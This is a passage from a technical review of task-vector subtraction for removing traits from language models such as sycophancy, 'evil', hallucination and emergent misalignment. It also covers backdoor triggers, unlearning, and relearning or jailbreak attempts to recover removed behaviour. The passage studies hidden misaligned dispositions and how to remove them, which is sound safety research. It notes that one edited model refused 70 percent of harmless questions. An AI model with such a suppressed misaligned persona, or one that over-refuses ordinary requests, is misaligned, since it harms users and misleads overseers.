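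This seems to conflict with Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that genuine and sycophantic agreement have separate directions. But they tested the model on questions it could already answer, so it could use its own knowledge to tell true claims from false ones. In the updating test, the model starts with a wrong answer and has to either keep it or defer to someone else. The factual check by Kelkar and colleagues also used claims that the model could already judge. Qwen got all 16 simple claims right both without steering and with the Skeptic or Judge vector, so the check could not show whether the vectors made it less open to correction.

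Ma and colleagues also tried to separate the two responses by removing the shared part from each steering direction. On TruthfulQA, 10 of 36 steering setups then improved both updating rates without increasing yielding, up from 5. The equivalent for weights would be to train a second task vector on justified corrections and remove its direction from the sycophancy vector before subtracting. That may not be enough, since the task vectors for the robot skills were nearly orthogonal and subtracting one still damaged the other skills.

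## Why subtraction damages more than the trait

A set of extraverted dialogues teaches a model more than extraversion. The dialogues also share a typical length, a chatty format and the habit of speaking as a person with feelings, and fine-tuning stores all of this in the same task vector. To a first approximation,

τ = c + t

where t is the part that changes the trait and c is the common component, which fine-tunes on similar data share whatever trait they teach. At λ = −1 the edit is −c − t, so the model loses conversational habits along with the trait.

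### A picture with two numbers

Let the first number in a vector stand for conversational habits and the second for extraversion. Suppose fine-tuning for high extraversion gives (3, 2) and fine-tuning for low extraversion gives (3, −2).

| Edit | Conversational habits | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Add the high vector | +3 | +2 |
| Add the low vector | +3 | −2 |
| Subtract the high vector | −3 | −2 |
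| Subtract the low vector | −3 | +2 |

All four edits move extraversion in the intended direction, but both subtractions also remove three units of conversational habits. Adding three units probably matters much less, because a chat model already converses well. That would explain why the "As an AI" disclaimers appeared when Sun and colleagues subtracted their personality vectors.

The cosine similarity between two task vectors roughly measures how much they share. For two opposite fine-tunes of equal length whose parts are at right angles, it equals c's share of the squared length minus t's share, which here is (9 − 4)/13, or 0.38. Purely opposite vectors would have a cosine of −1. Sun and colleagues found cosines above 0.3 among all ten of their vectors, including between the high and low versions of the same trait. By this formula, c makes up more than 30 percent of the squared length,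 and more than 65 percent if the vectors contain only c and t.

Sun and colleagues also compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' hidden states diverged from the base model's in the deeper layers on interview questions, but hardly differed on math problems. This suggests that the vectors mostly affect conversation, although the comparison covers only λ = 1.

A low cosine similarity between two vectors does not guarantee that subtracting one will leave the other's behavior intact, as Wang and colleagues found with their robot-skill vectors. Different weight changes can alter the same behavior, so weight disentanglement is defined by the model's outputs rather than the angles between vectors.

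### Removing the general ability first

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, tried to remove the common component from a vector before subtracting it. They trained two LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B, an "expert" on ordinary instruction data and an "anti-expert" on untruthful answers that ChatGPT wrote to the same instructions. The anti-expert's answers are false but fluent, so its adapter also contains language skills worth keeping.

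Their method treats each row of the two update matrices separately:

1. Scale both rows to length 1 and add them. The sum points halfway between the two, and Hu and colleagues take this direction as the general ability.
2. Project the anti-expert's row onto that direction and remove the projection. The remainder is the "deficiency".
3. Subtract a multiple of the deficiency from the expert's row.

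For example, suppose the expert's row is (4, 3) and the anti-expert's is (4, −3), where the first number is general ability and the second is truthfulness. The halfway direction is (1, 0). The anti-expert's projection onto it is (4, 0), which leaves a deficiency of (0, −3). Subtracting the whole anti-expert at λ = −1 gives (0, 6), which doubles truthfulness but erases general ability. Subtracting only the deficiency gives (4, 6).

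In the experiments, direct subtraction produced repetitive text beyond λ = −0.6, and an example answer at λ = −1 was completely garbled. Hu and colleagues could go to λ = −2 when they first removed the general ability from the weights being subtracted. Their method raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 31.3 to 34.6 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for the best direct subtraction. It also reduced toxic answers to 200 test instructions from 12.5 to 6 percent, compared with 10 percent for direct subtraction.

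One weakness of the method is that a halfway direction always exists, even between rows that share nothing. For example, with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), it counts half of the anti-expert's squared length as general ability.

### Finding the directions that vectors really share

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, check whether a direction is shared before removing it. They compare the task vector with those of other fine-tunes, one layer at a time:

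1. Take the layer's weight change W from each fine-tune and find its column space, the set of output directions in which W can push hidden states. The singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ gives a projection matrix P = UUᵀ. Multiplying by P leaves a vector inside the column space unchanged and removes whatever lies outside it.
2. Multiply the projection matrices of two fine-tunes, P₁P₂, and compute the eigenvalues of the product. A direction in both column spaces passes through unchanged and has eigenvalue 1. A direction at right angles to one of the spaces has eigenvalue 0. In between, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between the two spaces.
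3. Count directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared. Real fine-tunes never align perfectly, so a threshold of 1 would find nothing. For two fine-tunes, 0.85 allows an angle of about 23 degrees.
4. Project the task vector onto the shared directions to get its shared component, and subtract that from the task vector to get its unique component.
5. Apply only the unique component, with λ below zero.

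Suppose a toxic fine-tune pushes hidden states along directions 1 and 2, and a physics fine-tune pushes them along directions 1 and 3. The projection matrices have diagonals (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Their product has diagonal (1, 0, 0), so only direction 1 is shared, and the unique component of the toxic vector pushes along direction 2.

The column space of a weight change does not depend on the change's size or sign. Two exactly opposite fine-tunes therefore have the same column space, so the method would count everything as shared and leave nothing to subtract. To avoid this, the comparison fine-tunes need to be unrelated to the trait. Their column spaces must also leave out some directions, because the column space of a full-rank square matrix covers every direction.

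Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two collections of toxic text, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. They compared the two resulting vectors with those of public fine-tunes on subjects such as physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire, then subtracted the components unique to the toxic vectors. Lower toxicity scores are better. The last column shows the average score on four tests, which cover math, reasoning, general knowledge and multilingual question answering. It has one figure for each toxic vector where the paper gives both.

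| Version | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Ordinary task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique component subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 / 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

The paper's headline figure of 47 percent less toxicity on ToxiGen is a drop of 47 percentage points, or 59 percent of the original score. Subtracting the ordinary vector lowered the score by only 6 points and hurt performance on the control tasks more. Using the unique component reduced the side effects but didn't eliminate them. General-knowledge accuracy was 41.7 percent in the base model, 37.8 percent after ordinary subtraction and about 39.6 percent with the unique component. Model Surgery, which uses a probe of the hidden states to find and edit weights linked to toxicity, did slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts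 and on the control tasks.

### How the damage grows with the coefficient

As Damirchi and colleagues made λ more negative, toxicity kept falling, while control accuracy held steady at first and then dropped. When they compared the toxic vector with more fine-tunes, the drop came at a more negative λ. Results were worst when they compared it with only two models, both trained for chat, and best when they used the whole pool. A comparison can reveal only what the two fine-tunes have in common, so using two chat models may identify conversational habits as shared but leave other abilities, such as factual question answering, in the "unique" component.

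The eigenvalue threshold matters for the same reason. If it is too high, shared directions count as unique, and math accuracy falls sharply as the subtraction gets stronger. If it is too low, as it was at 0.8, some toxic directions count as shared and stay in the model, which leaves it more toxic. A pool that contains the trait would have a similar effect. Damirchi and colleagues' pool included two "uncensored" chat models, which could share directions with a toxic vector.

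*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) measured how side effects grew in image classifiers, using negation vectors transferred from other models. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points.

| λ | Task to remove | CIFAR-100 (control) | ImageNet (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 23.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| −1 | 35.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Doubling λ removed about 50% more of the target skill but roughly quadrupled the damage to the controls, as the λ² term of the Taylor expansion predicts. Past λ = −1, target and control accuracy fell in parallel, so further subtraction only degraded the model.

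### What several runs on the same data can reveal

*NegMerge* (2024) makes the opposite comparison by fine-tuning several models on the same data to be forgotten, with different training settings. It keeps only the weight changes that have the same sign in every run and averages them. For example, task vectors of (0.4, 0.3, −0.1) and (0.6, −0.2, −0.3) merge into (0.5, 0, −0.2). The reasoning is that a change whose sign varies with the settings has little to do with the data.

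This filters out accidents of training, which were large for the robot skills, but it would not remove the common component, because every run on flattering dialogues also teaches the model their format. A thorough edit could keep what recurs across runs on the trait data and discard what also appears in unrelated fine-tunes. Training can also reduce the overlap in advance. Liu and colleagues used an orthogonality penalty that made the vectors of different image tasks less similar.

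### Subtracting one fine-tune from its opposite

Another way to remove the common component is to train two opposite fine-tunes and take the difference. Write

τ₊ = c + t + n₊
τ₋ = c − t + n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are whatever only one of the two fine-tunes learned. Then

τ₊ − τ₋ = 2t + n₊ − n₋

Subtracting n₋ from n₊ cancels the component they share and doubles the trait part. In the two-number picture, (3, 2) − (3, −2) = (0, 4), which changes only extraversion. If n₊ and n₋ are unrelated and equally large, their difference is only about 1.4 times as long as either.

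The common part doesn't cancel completely if one fine-tune learns it more thoroughly, for instance because its answers are longer. If the low vector is (2, −2), the difference is (1, 4), which still has 1 unit of the common component. Multiplying the difference by 6 gives (6, 24), which has twice as much of the common component as the original high vector. This may be why Llama lost its math ability when Perin and colleagues subtracted 6 times their contrastive hallucination vector.

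Closely matched training data should improve the cancellation. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with direct preference optimization on pairs of answers, one more helpful than the other. They trained the opposite model on the same prompts and answers with the labels swapped. They did the same for harmlessness.

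The opposite vectors had cosines between −0.47 and −0.71 in three models. By the earlier formula, the common component is at most 14 to 27 percent of the squared length, below the 30 percent minimum for the personality vectors. Chance differences between training runs don't explain why the cosines fall short of −1, because repeated runs on Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly identical vectors, with cosines of at least 0.998. So the two fine-tunes learn something that doesn't reverse when the labels are swapped.

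On Llama-3.1-8B, Liang and colleagues varied the coefficient of each difference vector from −1 to 1. Helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly, and negative values had the expected opposite effect. Using the full difference also worked better than using only the positive fine-tune, raising that model's harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25. But this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of cancellation. If the two vectors are equally long, the reported cosines make their difference 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as either one, so the edit was also stronger.

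Subtracting one vector from another can also amplify noise. When Liang and colleagues trained the same model with reinforcement learning instead of preference optimization, repeated runs of each fine-tune still gave similar vectors, with cosines around 0.9. But the differences between opposite fine-tunes had cosines of only 0.21 to 0.26 across runs. If the equations above hold, the part that reverses between opposite fine-tunes made up only about 2 percent of each vector's squared length. Subtraction removed most of what the runs had in common and left mainly their accidental differences. The difference vectors still raised the helpfulness and harmlessness scores further than the preference-optimization ones, but the edited model refused 70 percent of harmless questions, compared with 10 percent.

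### Subtracting several traits at once

If three vectors share a component c and have separate trait parts t₁, t₂ and t₃, subtracting all of them gives −3c − t₁ − t₂ − t₃, which removes the shared component three times but each trait part only once. Perin and colleagues tested such combinations with their vectors for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, using prompts that elicit each trait.

When Perin and colleagues subtracted any one ordinary task vector from Llama, the model's score on GSM8K, the math benchmark, changed little. The table compares the sum of those separate drops with the drop from subtracting the vectors together, in percentage points.

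| Vectors subtracted | Sum of separate losses | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and hallucination | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| Evil and sycophancy | 1.6 | 10.1 |
| Evil and hallucination | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| All three | 3.1 | 44.2 |

The separate losses are small enough to be mostly noise, but the combined losses are not. If the damage grew with the square of the common component, three vectors would cause about nine times the loss of one, or 9 points. The actual loss was almost five times that, so even a quadratic model underestimates the damage. Adding vectors can cause similar interference. In one of Wang and colleagues' robot experiments, adding two skill vectors disabled a control skill, while the target skill still succeeded 65 percent of the time.

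The next table gives the results of subtracting all three vectors, for the ordinary, contrastive and training-free versions.

| Model and edit | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | General knowledge | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6 | 32.9 |
| Llama, contrastive | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, training-free | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
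| Qwen, base | 69.9 | 79.9 | 64.7 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 3.2 | 31.8 | 6.5 | 71.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen, contrastive | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 70.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen, training-free | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 69.7 | 69.6 |

With ordinary vectors on Llama, combining the edits suppressed sycophancy more than its own vector did alone (a score of 6.2 rather than 32.3) but suppressed hallucination less (44.7 rather than 26.0). A damaged model may make more things up. It may also follow instructions less closely, including the instruction to flatter, which would lower the sycophancy score without making the model more honest.

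On Qwen, subtracting ordinary vectors together reduced coherence, even though the benchmarks suggest that they combine safely. On the questions that elicit evil, coherence was 92.8 after subtracting the evil vector alone and 43.2 after subtracting all three. A multiple-choice knowledge test can miss this damage because the model doesn't have to write a connected answer.

The contrastive results on Llama suggest that the hallucination vector caused the damage more than combining vectors did. Math accuracy was below 2 percent for every combination that included hallucination, but 76.9 percent when only evil and sycophancy were subtracted. On Qwen, subtracting the evil vector alone cut math accuracy to 15.7 percent, while subtracting all three vectors left it at 60.5 percent. The unwanted parts of the vectors may have partly canceled one another.

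The training-free edits combined best on Llama. Each is a rank-one change to a few matrices, which leaves less room for the edits to interfere with each other. Their steering vectors are also differences between opposite behaviors, which cancels much of what the two kinds of answer share. If the edits use the same average input μ, adding them is exactly equivalent to making one edit from the sum of their steering directions. Perin and colleagues estimated μ separately for each trait, so this holds only approximately.

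Even these edits degraded the models. On Llama's sycophancy questions, coherence fell from 90.2 with the sycophancy edit alone to 61.1 with all three edits. Qwen's math accuracy fell by 9 points, although the hallucination edit alone accounts for 6 of them.

### Repeated subtraction over time

Developers may also subtract vectors one after another as they find new problems. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this for facts instead of traits in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*. In each round, they fine-tune the current model on the text to be forgotten, then subtract the resulting weight change from that model.

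They identify two causes of damage. Every round reduces general ability somewhat, and the losses add up. Earlier rounds also partly erase the text that later rounds are supposed to remove. The gradient of the standard training loss is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, so half-forgotten text can produce larger weight changes. Subtracting these changes removes too much.

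The same could happen to the common component of trait vectors. Suppose every fine-tune raises conversational habits to a level of 3, and the base model starts at 0. The first task vector contains 3 units, and subtracting it from the base model leaves the level at −3. If the next fine-tune starts from that model, it has to add 6 units to reach 3, and subtracting those from its starting point leaves −9. A third round leaves −21. If all three vectors were computed from the original base model, subtracting them would leave only −9. Real fine-tuning may not restore everything, but this simplified example is a reason to compute the vectors from one fixed base model where possible.

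Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method, ALKN, changes how the vectors are trained:

- It gives less weight to text that the model has already partly forgotten.
- A learned mask restricts each round to a subset of the weights, chosen to avoid those that earlier rounds changed and to protect performance on a set of text to keep.
- Weights that earlier rounds did change get a lower learning rate.

They tested it on Phi-1.5 with facts about fictional authors, removing the facts about four authors per round. "Overlap" is the similarity between the model's answers and the facts to be forgotten, and the researchers treat about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting. "Utility" combines several measures of what the model should retain, and started at 0.524.

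| Round | Plain subtraction, overlap | Plain subtraction, utility | ALKN, overlap | ALKN, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.396 | 0.483 | 0.370 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.458 | 0.367 | 0.485 |
| 3 | 0.357 | 0.387 | 0.368 | 0.463 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.325 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 0.303 | 0.296 | 0.331 | 0.453 |

After five rounds, plain subtraction had lost 43 percent of the original utility and ALKN had lost 13 percent. Some of the difference arose because plain subtraction made the model forget more than necessary in the last rounds. Removing any one part of ALKN lowered its final utility to between 0.34 and 0.39, but those versions also caused more forgetting, so the figures don't show exactly how much each part contributes.

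### Checks for a careful edit

The following checks help to separate the removal of a trait from the loss of everything trained alongside it:

- **Subtract a random vector of the same length in every layer.** As in the experiments of Ilharco and colleagues, this shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the edit alone. But a random vector contains no common component, so this check says nothing about the loss of shared habits.
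- **Subtract a matched neutral fine-tune.** Train it on the same prompts, with answers of the same format and length that don't show the trait. Its task vector is roughly c, so any damage from subtracting it at the same λ comes from the common component. Subtracting τ minus this neutral vector should then do less harm, provided that both fine-tunes learned the common part equally well.
- **Score coherence on the prompts that measure the trait.** On Qwen, this exposed damage that the knowledge and math tests missed.
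- **Use several control tasks, including ordinary conversation, and report each one.** The base model must do well enough on a task for a decline to be visible. Llama-2-7B solved only 14.6 percent of the math problems in Damirchi and colleagues' tests, which left little to lose.
- **Repeat all of these at each λ and after each additional vector.** Three of Perin and colleagues' vectors looked almost harmless to Llama's math ability one at a time, and together they cut it by more than half.

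## Whether a subtracted trait is gone or only suppressed

A model that stops flattering its users after a subtraction may have lost the ability to flatter, or it may still have the ability and use it less often. An average trait score can't separate these possibilities. Three stricter tests come closer:

- With eliciting prompts, the trait stays absent even when an instruction asks for it.
- On unfamiliar inputs, it stays absent on questions unlike those used to build and tune the edit.
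- After a little further fine-tuning, on examples of the trait or on unrelated data, it doesn't come back.

Any model can learn to flatter from enough examples, so the fine-tuning test needs a reference for how quickly the trait should return. In machine unlearning, which tries to make models forget particular training data, the reference is a model retrained without that data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless data that doesn't include the forgotten examples. Ideally, a retrained model would not recover those examples, but unlearned models tend to.

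A reference model that never had the trait is easy to get if the trait came from a recent fine-tune, because switching off the adapter restores the earlier model. If the base model learned the trait in pretraining, getting the reference would require repeating the pretraining without any text that shows the trait.

The survey *SoK* (2025) classifies task-vector subtraction as a method intended to remove knowledge, because it changes the model's weights. It also argues that LoRA can't truly erase anything, since the base weights stay frozen. Both descriptions fit a negated adapter, which gives the same outputs whether a developer keeps it separate or merges it into the weights. Therefore, only tests of the model's behavior can settle whether the trait is gone or only suppressed.

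### What the tests have found so far

Negated models had mixed results on the first two tests. Under eliciting prompts, subtracting ordinary task vectors left some sycophancy, while the training-free vectors of Perin and colleagues nearly eliminated evil and hallucination. On unfamiliar inputs, the five robot skills that Wang and colleagues retested stayed suppressed, but the training-free sycophancy vector had little effect on how often models agreed with users' opinions.

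Evidence on relearning comes mainly from edits other than subtraction. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), researchers used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B forget a set of training data, then tried several ways to recover the forgotten data.

| Recovery attempt | Score on the forgotten data |
|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 78.90 |
| None (after unlearning) | 0.00 |
| Compressing the weights to 4 bits | 0.00 |
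| Five examples in the prompt | 0.01 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.03 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.03 |
| Further fine-tuning | 78.21 |

Anyone who tested only with prompts would have concluded that the data was gone. Fine-tuning also returned the model's internal representations almost to their state before unlearning.

Retraining on part of the forgotten material can bring back the rest. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) shows this in two toy problems, where a model unlearns tasks A and B and then relearns only B. Relearning B restored 93 percent of the original performance on A in a simple classification problem and 73 percent in a tiny language model with three tokens.

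Task-vector arithmetic gives a rough prediction of what happens when a negated model is fine-tuned on the trait again. Suppose that fine-tuning on flattering answers changes the weights by about τ, whether it starts from the base model θ₀ or the negated model θ₀ − τ. Repeating the fine-tune on the negated model then brings it back to roughly θ₀. In the poem example, this would raise the log-odds of praise from −6.3 to −3.0, while the same training raises the base model's log-odds from −3.0 to 0.3.

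This prediction implies that subtraction at λ = −1 only delays the trait by one training run. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the base model and the negated model on the same flattering answers and comparing their scores at each step. If flattery returned much faster than predicted, that would suggest the mechanism for it was still intact. A slower return would suggest that the edit had destroyed part of the mechanism.

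### A disposition that exists before fine-tuning

The main argument for suppression is that many traits are capacities the base model already has. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the source of this behavior in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as careful. Because the answer was identical, the difference in hidden states over its tokens reflected what the model had read about the writer. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and used the four strongest directions in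 each to define a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the hidden states throughout a fine-tune on bad advice. None of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27.7 percent without the intervention and 27.5 percent when a random subspace of the same dimension was removed instead. The intervention also prevented the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed a more general ability to play a bad character.

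Adding the directions to the hidden states of the original model, without any fine-tuning, made it give misaligned answers. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of answers stayed coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment.

The original model therefore scores zero on misalignment even though it contains directions that can produce it. Undoing a fine-tune only restores that model. Subtracting further, so that λ is below zero relative to the original model, might weaken the directions themselves or just push hidden states away from them.

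### How projection differs from subtraction

Nadaf's method for removing the directions was projection, which sets the hidden state's component along them to zero. For a single direction v of length 1, it replaces a hidden state h with

h − (v·h)v

where v·h is how far h extends along v. Subtracting a fixed amount c gives h − cv instead. The table compares the two for c = 2.

| Component along v | After subtracting 2 | After projection |
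|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 |

Projection adjusts to how much of the trait each input shows, and applying it again has no further effect. Subtraction removes the same amount from every input, so it leaves some of the trait in the strongest cases and pushes inputs that showed none of it below zero. Negating an adapter resembles subtraction to the extent that the adapter's effect is the same across inputs, so a single λ can be too small for some prompts and too large for others.

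During training, the two operations can have opposite effects. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of a misalignment direction from their hidden states. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers over three training runs.

| Model | No steering | Misalignment direction subtracted | Random direction |
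|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5 to 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2 | 28.4 | 12.0 |

Subtraction made misalignment worse. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the subtraction by moving the model further along the direction. Nadaf points out that misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 percent when a direction was instead projected out during training. That run also differed in using insecure code and a LoRA adapter.

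Projection works less well once the behavior has formed. When Drake and Eberstadt projected the direction out of an already misaligned 32-billion-parameter model, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21.4 to 9.8 percent. In Nadaf's experiments, projection at that stage removed 36 percent of the misalignment. Either other parts of the network also carry the behavior, or projection is a weaker intervention at this stage.

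### Testing a weight edit without retraining

Nadaf also tried to remove the disposition by editing the weights after training. One edit subtracted the part of a fine-tune's weight change that lay along the persona directions. This had no useful effect, probably because that part made up only 0.3 percent of the change.

Another edit projected the directions out of the matrices that write to the hidden state. To test whether this had removed the disposition or hidden it, Nadaf injected the directions into the edited model and measured the dose at which misaligned answers became more likely. Removing the disposition should raise that dose, but it stayed at 0.15 after the edit. About 97 percent of the structure reappeared inside the subspace that the edit had cleared, and a trigger prompt brought the misaligned tendency back.

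These failures are weak evidence against ordinary negation. The edits used directions in the weights that overlap with misalignment hardly more than chance would predict. The fine-tune's own changes were concentrated elsewhere, and ordinary negation subtracts the full task vector, which includes those changes. Nadaf's test also compared the probabilities of prewritten answers, not text that the edited models generated.

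The injection test could still be useful for negated models because it needs no training, but passing it would not prove that the trait is gone. Drake and Eberstadt injected two misalignment directions into the same untouched 32-billion-parameter model at the same strength. One produced misaligned answers 11.5 percent of the time, and the other produced none in 800 attempts. A model can therefore pass the test with one direction and fail it with another.

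### Edits that come closer to removal

The evidence for removal is better when the unwanted behavior came from identifiable training data. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) try to make an image classifier trained on every class forget one of them, without training a separate task vector for that class. In each layer, they find the few directions that contain most of the class's hidden states. They then subtract the part of the original weight change that acts on those directions, with a penalty for directions that the other classes also use.

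With one direction for the unwanted class and one for the rest, the best solution to their objective removes this fraction of the weight change:

1/(1 + γ + βc²)

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, β is the penalty for affecting the other classes, and γ limits the size of the edit. The edit works like a projection that weakens where the classes overlap. With γ = 0 and β = 4, it removes everything along a direction that only the unwanted class uses, but only a fifth along a direction that all classes share.

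Tang and colleagues checked for traces of the forgotten class with membership-inference attacks, which estimate whether a particular example was in the training data. The attacks revealed about as much as they did for a model retrained without the class. This is stronger evidence of removal than low accuracy on the class, though it doesn't show how quickly the model would relearn it.

The method fails on a random subset of images because those images have no directions of their own. It may have a similar problem with behavioral traits, since they often share their inputs with other abilities. Tang and colleagues also tried the method on a 3-billion-parameter language model, but only in a preliminary study.

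### Subtracting a proxy vector

Developers often don't have the data that caused a problem. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, use a small stand-in dataset with the same kind of flaw. In this case the flawed model is the base model θ₀, and the procedure is:

1. Collect images that the model has not seen and corrupt them in the suspected way, for example by giving them random labels.
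2. Fine-tune the flawed model on these images, which strengthens the flaw. The weight change is the proxy vector τ.
3. Subtract a multiple of τ from the flawed model, trying values of λ from −0.05 to −4.
4. Choose λ using only the stand-in images. For label noise, the best value is the one at which images with similar hidden states most consistently get the same prediction, with a penalty for ignoring some classes.

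*SEPS* (2025) describes a similar recipe for language models, but it trains on the actual text to be forgotten until the model overfits it.

Mozafari and colleagues first tested the method on models that had memorized wrong labels. The table shows CLIP's percent accuracy on clean test images.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Flawed model | Fine-tuned on clean labels | Proxy vector subtracted | Trained without wrong labels |
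|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60% | 57.1 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 51.9 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 98.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 89.8 |

Subtraction recovered most of the lost accuracy in these cases, even though the proxy images had no correct labels. A random vector of the same length recovered almost nothing. Subtraction recovered an average of only 27 percent of the lost accuracy in networks trained from random starting weights.

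The other test used a poison trigger, a white patch in the corner of some training images that teaches the model to assign patched images to one class. For triggers, Mozafari and colleagues chose the weakest subtraction that cut the attack's success rate to at most 1 percent on the stand-in images. The table gives clean accuracy, then the attack's success rate, for the image model DINOv3.

| Dataset and share of poisoned images | Flawed model | Fine-tuned on clean images | Proxy vector subtracted |
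|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2% | 98.6 / 100 | 98.4 / 100 | 98.1 / 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 98.5 / 100 | 98.4 / 100 | 98.0 / 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 2% | 89.3 / 100 | 88.6 / 99.6 | 85.8 / 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 89.0 / 100 | 88.2 / 100 | 72.8 / 1.5 |

The patch works like an eliciting prompt, and the attack rates were measured on training images outside the stand-in set. So these edits pass versions of two of the three tests, although they can greatly reduce accuracy. In CLIP's hidden states, images with the patch had formed their own cluster, and they moved back to their true classes as the subtraction grew stronger. The results don't show how easily further training would restore the trigger.

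Fine-tuning on clean images left the trigger intact because those images never contain the patch, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to it. The angles between the weight changes fit this explanation. For triggers, the proxy vector was nearly orthogonal to the change from clean fine-tuning. For random label noise, the cosine similarity between the two was about −0.1, and for systematic label errors it reached −0.45. Subtracting a label-noise vector therefore moves the weights partly in the direction that training on correct labels would.

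Proxy vectors made with different random labels also resembled one another, which suggests that they capture the general effect of noisy labels and not just particular mistakes. But they were nearly orthogonal to the total weight change from the flawed model's original training. If that change were the sum of perpendicular clean and corrupt parts, the corrupt part's cosine with the total would equal its length divided by the total length. A cosine near zero therefore means either that the corrupt part was very small or that the proxy vector counteracts the flaw through different weights. The second case would be closer to suppression, even if the attack rate fell to near zero.

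### Training the trait away

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of good behavior. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how well this reverses emergent misalignment. Their data covered three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They misaligned models using data from one combination of subject and task, then fine-tuned them on good answers from each of the twelve combinations.

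Most of these fine-tunes reduced misalignment to nearly zero on a broad set of 240 unfamiliar prompts, even when the good answers came from a different task than the harmful ones. Training on outputs or scores from an aligned teacher model also brought misalignment close to its original level.

Misalignment spread less completely in the other direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers 83 percent of the time, but their students did so only 58 to 72 percent, depending on the training method. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training explains the difference. If so, the harmful fine-tuning had suppressed the models' good behavior without removing it, and realignment may likewise only suppress the misalignment.

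Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to greatly reduce misalignment. The second round of risky training misaligned the model again when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. The model had seemed to resist this in their initial test, where the safe answers were much longer.

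The apparent immunity was thus an effect of the training data's length. Rao and colleagues studied one model and, as Nadaf notes, reported no repeated runs. Their result also doesn't show that misalignment had survived in a hidden form, since the same training could also misalign the original model. Hidden misalignment should return faster than it first appeared, so the decisive test is to compare the learning curves of the realigned and original models.
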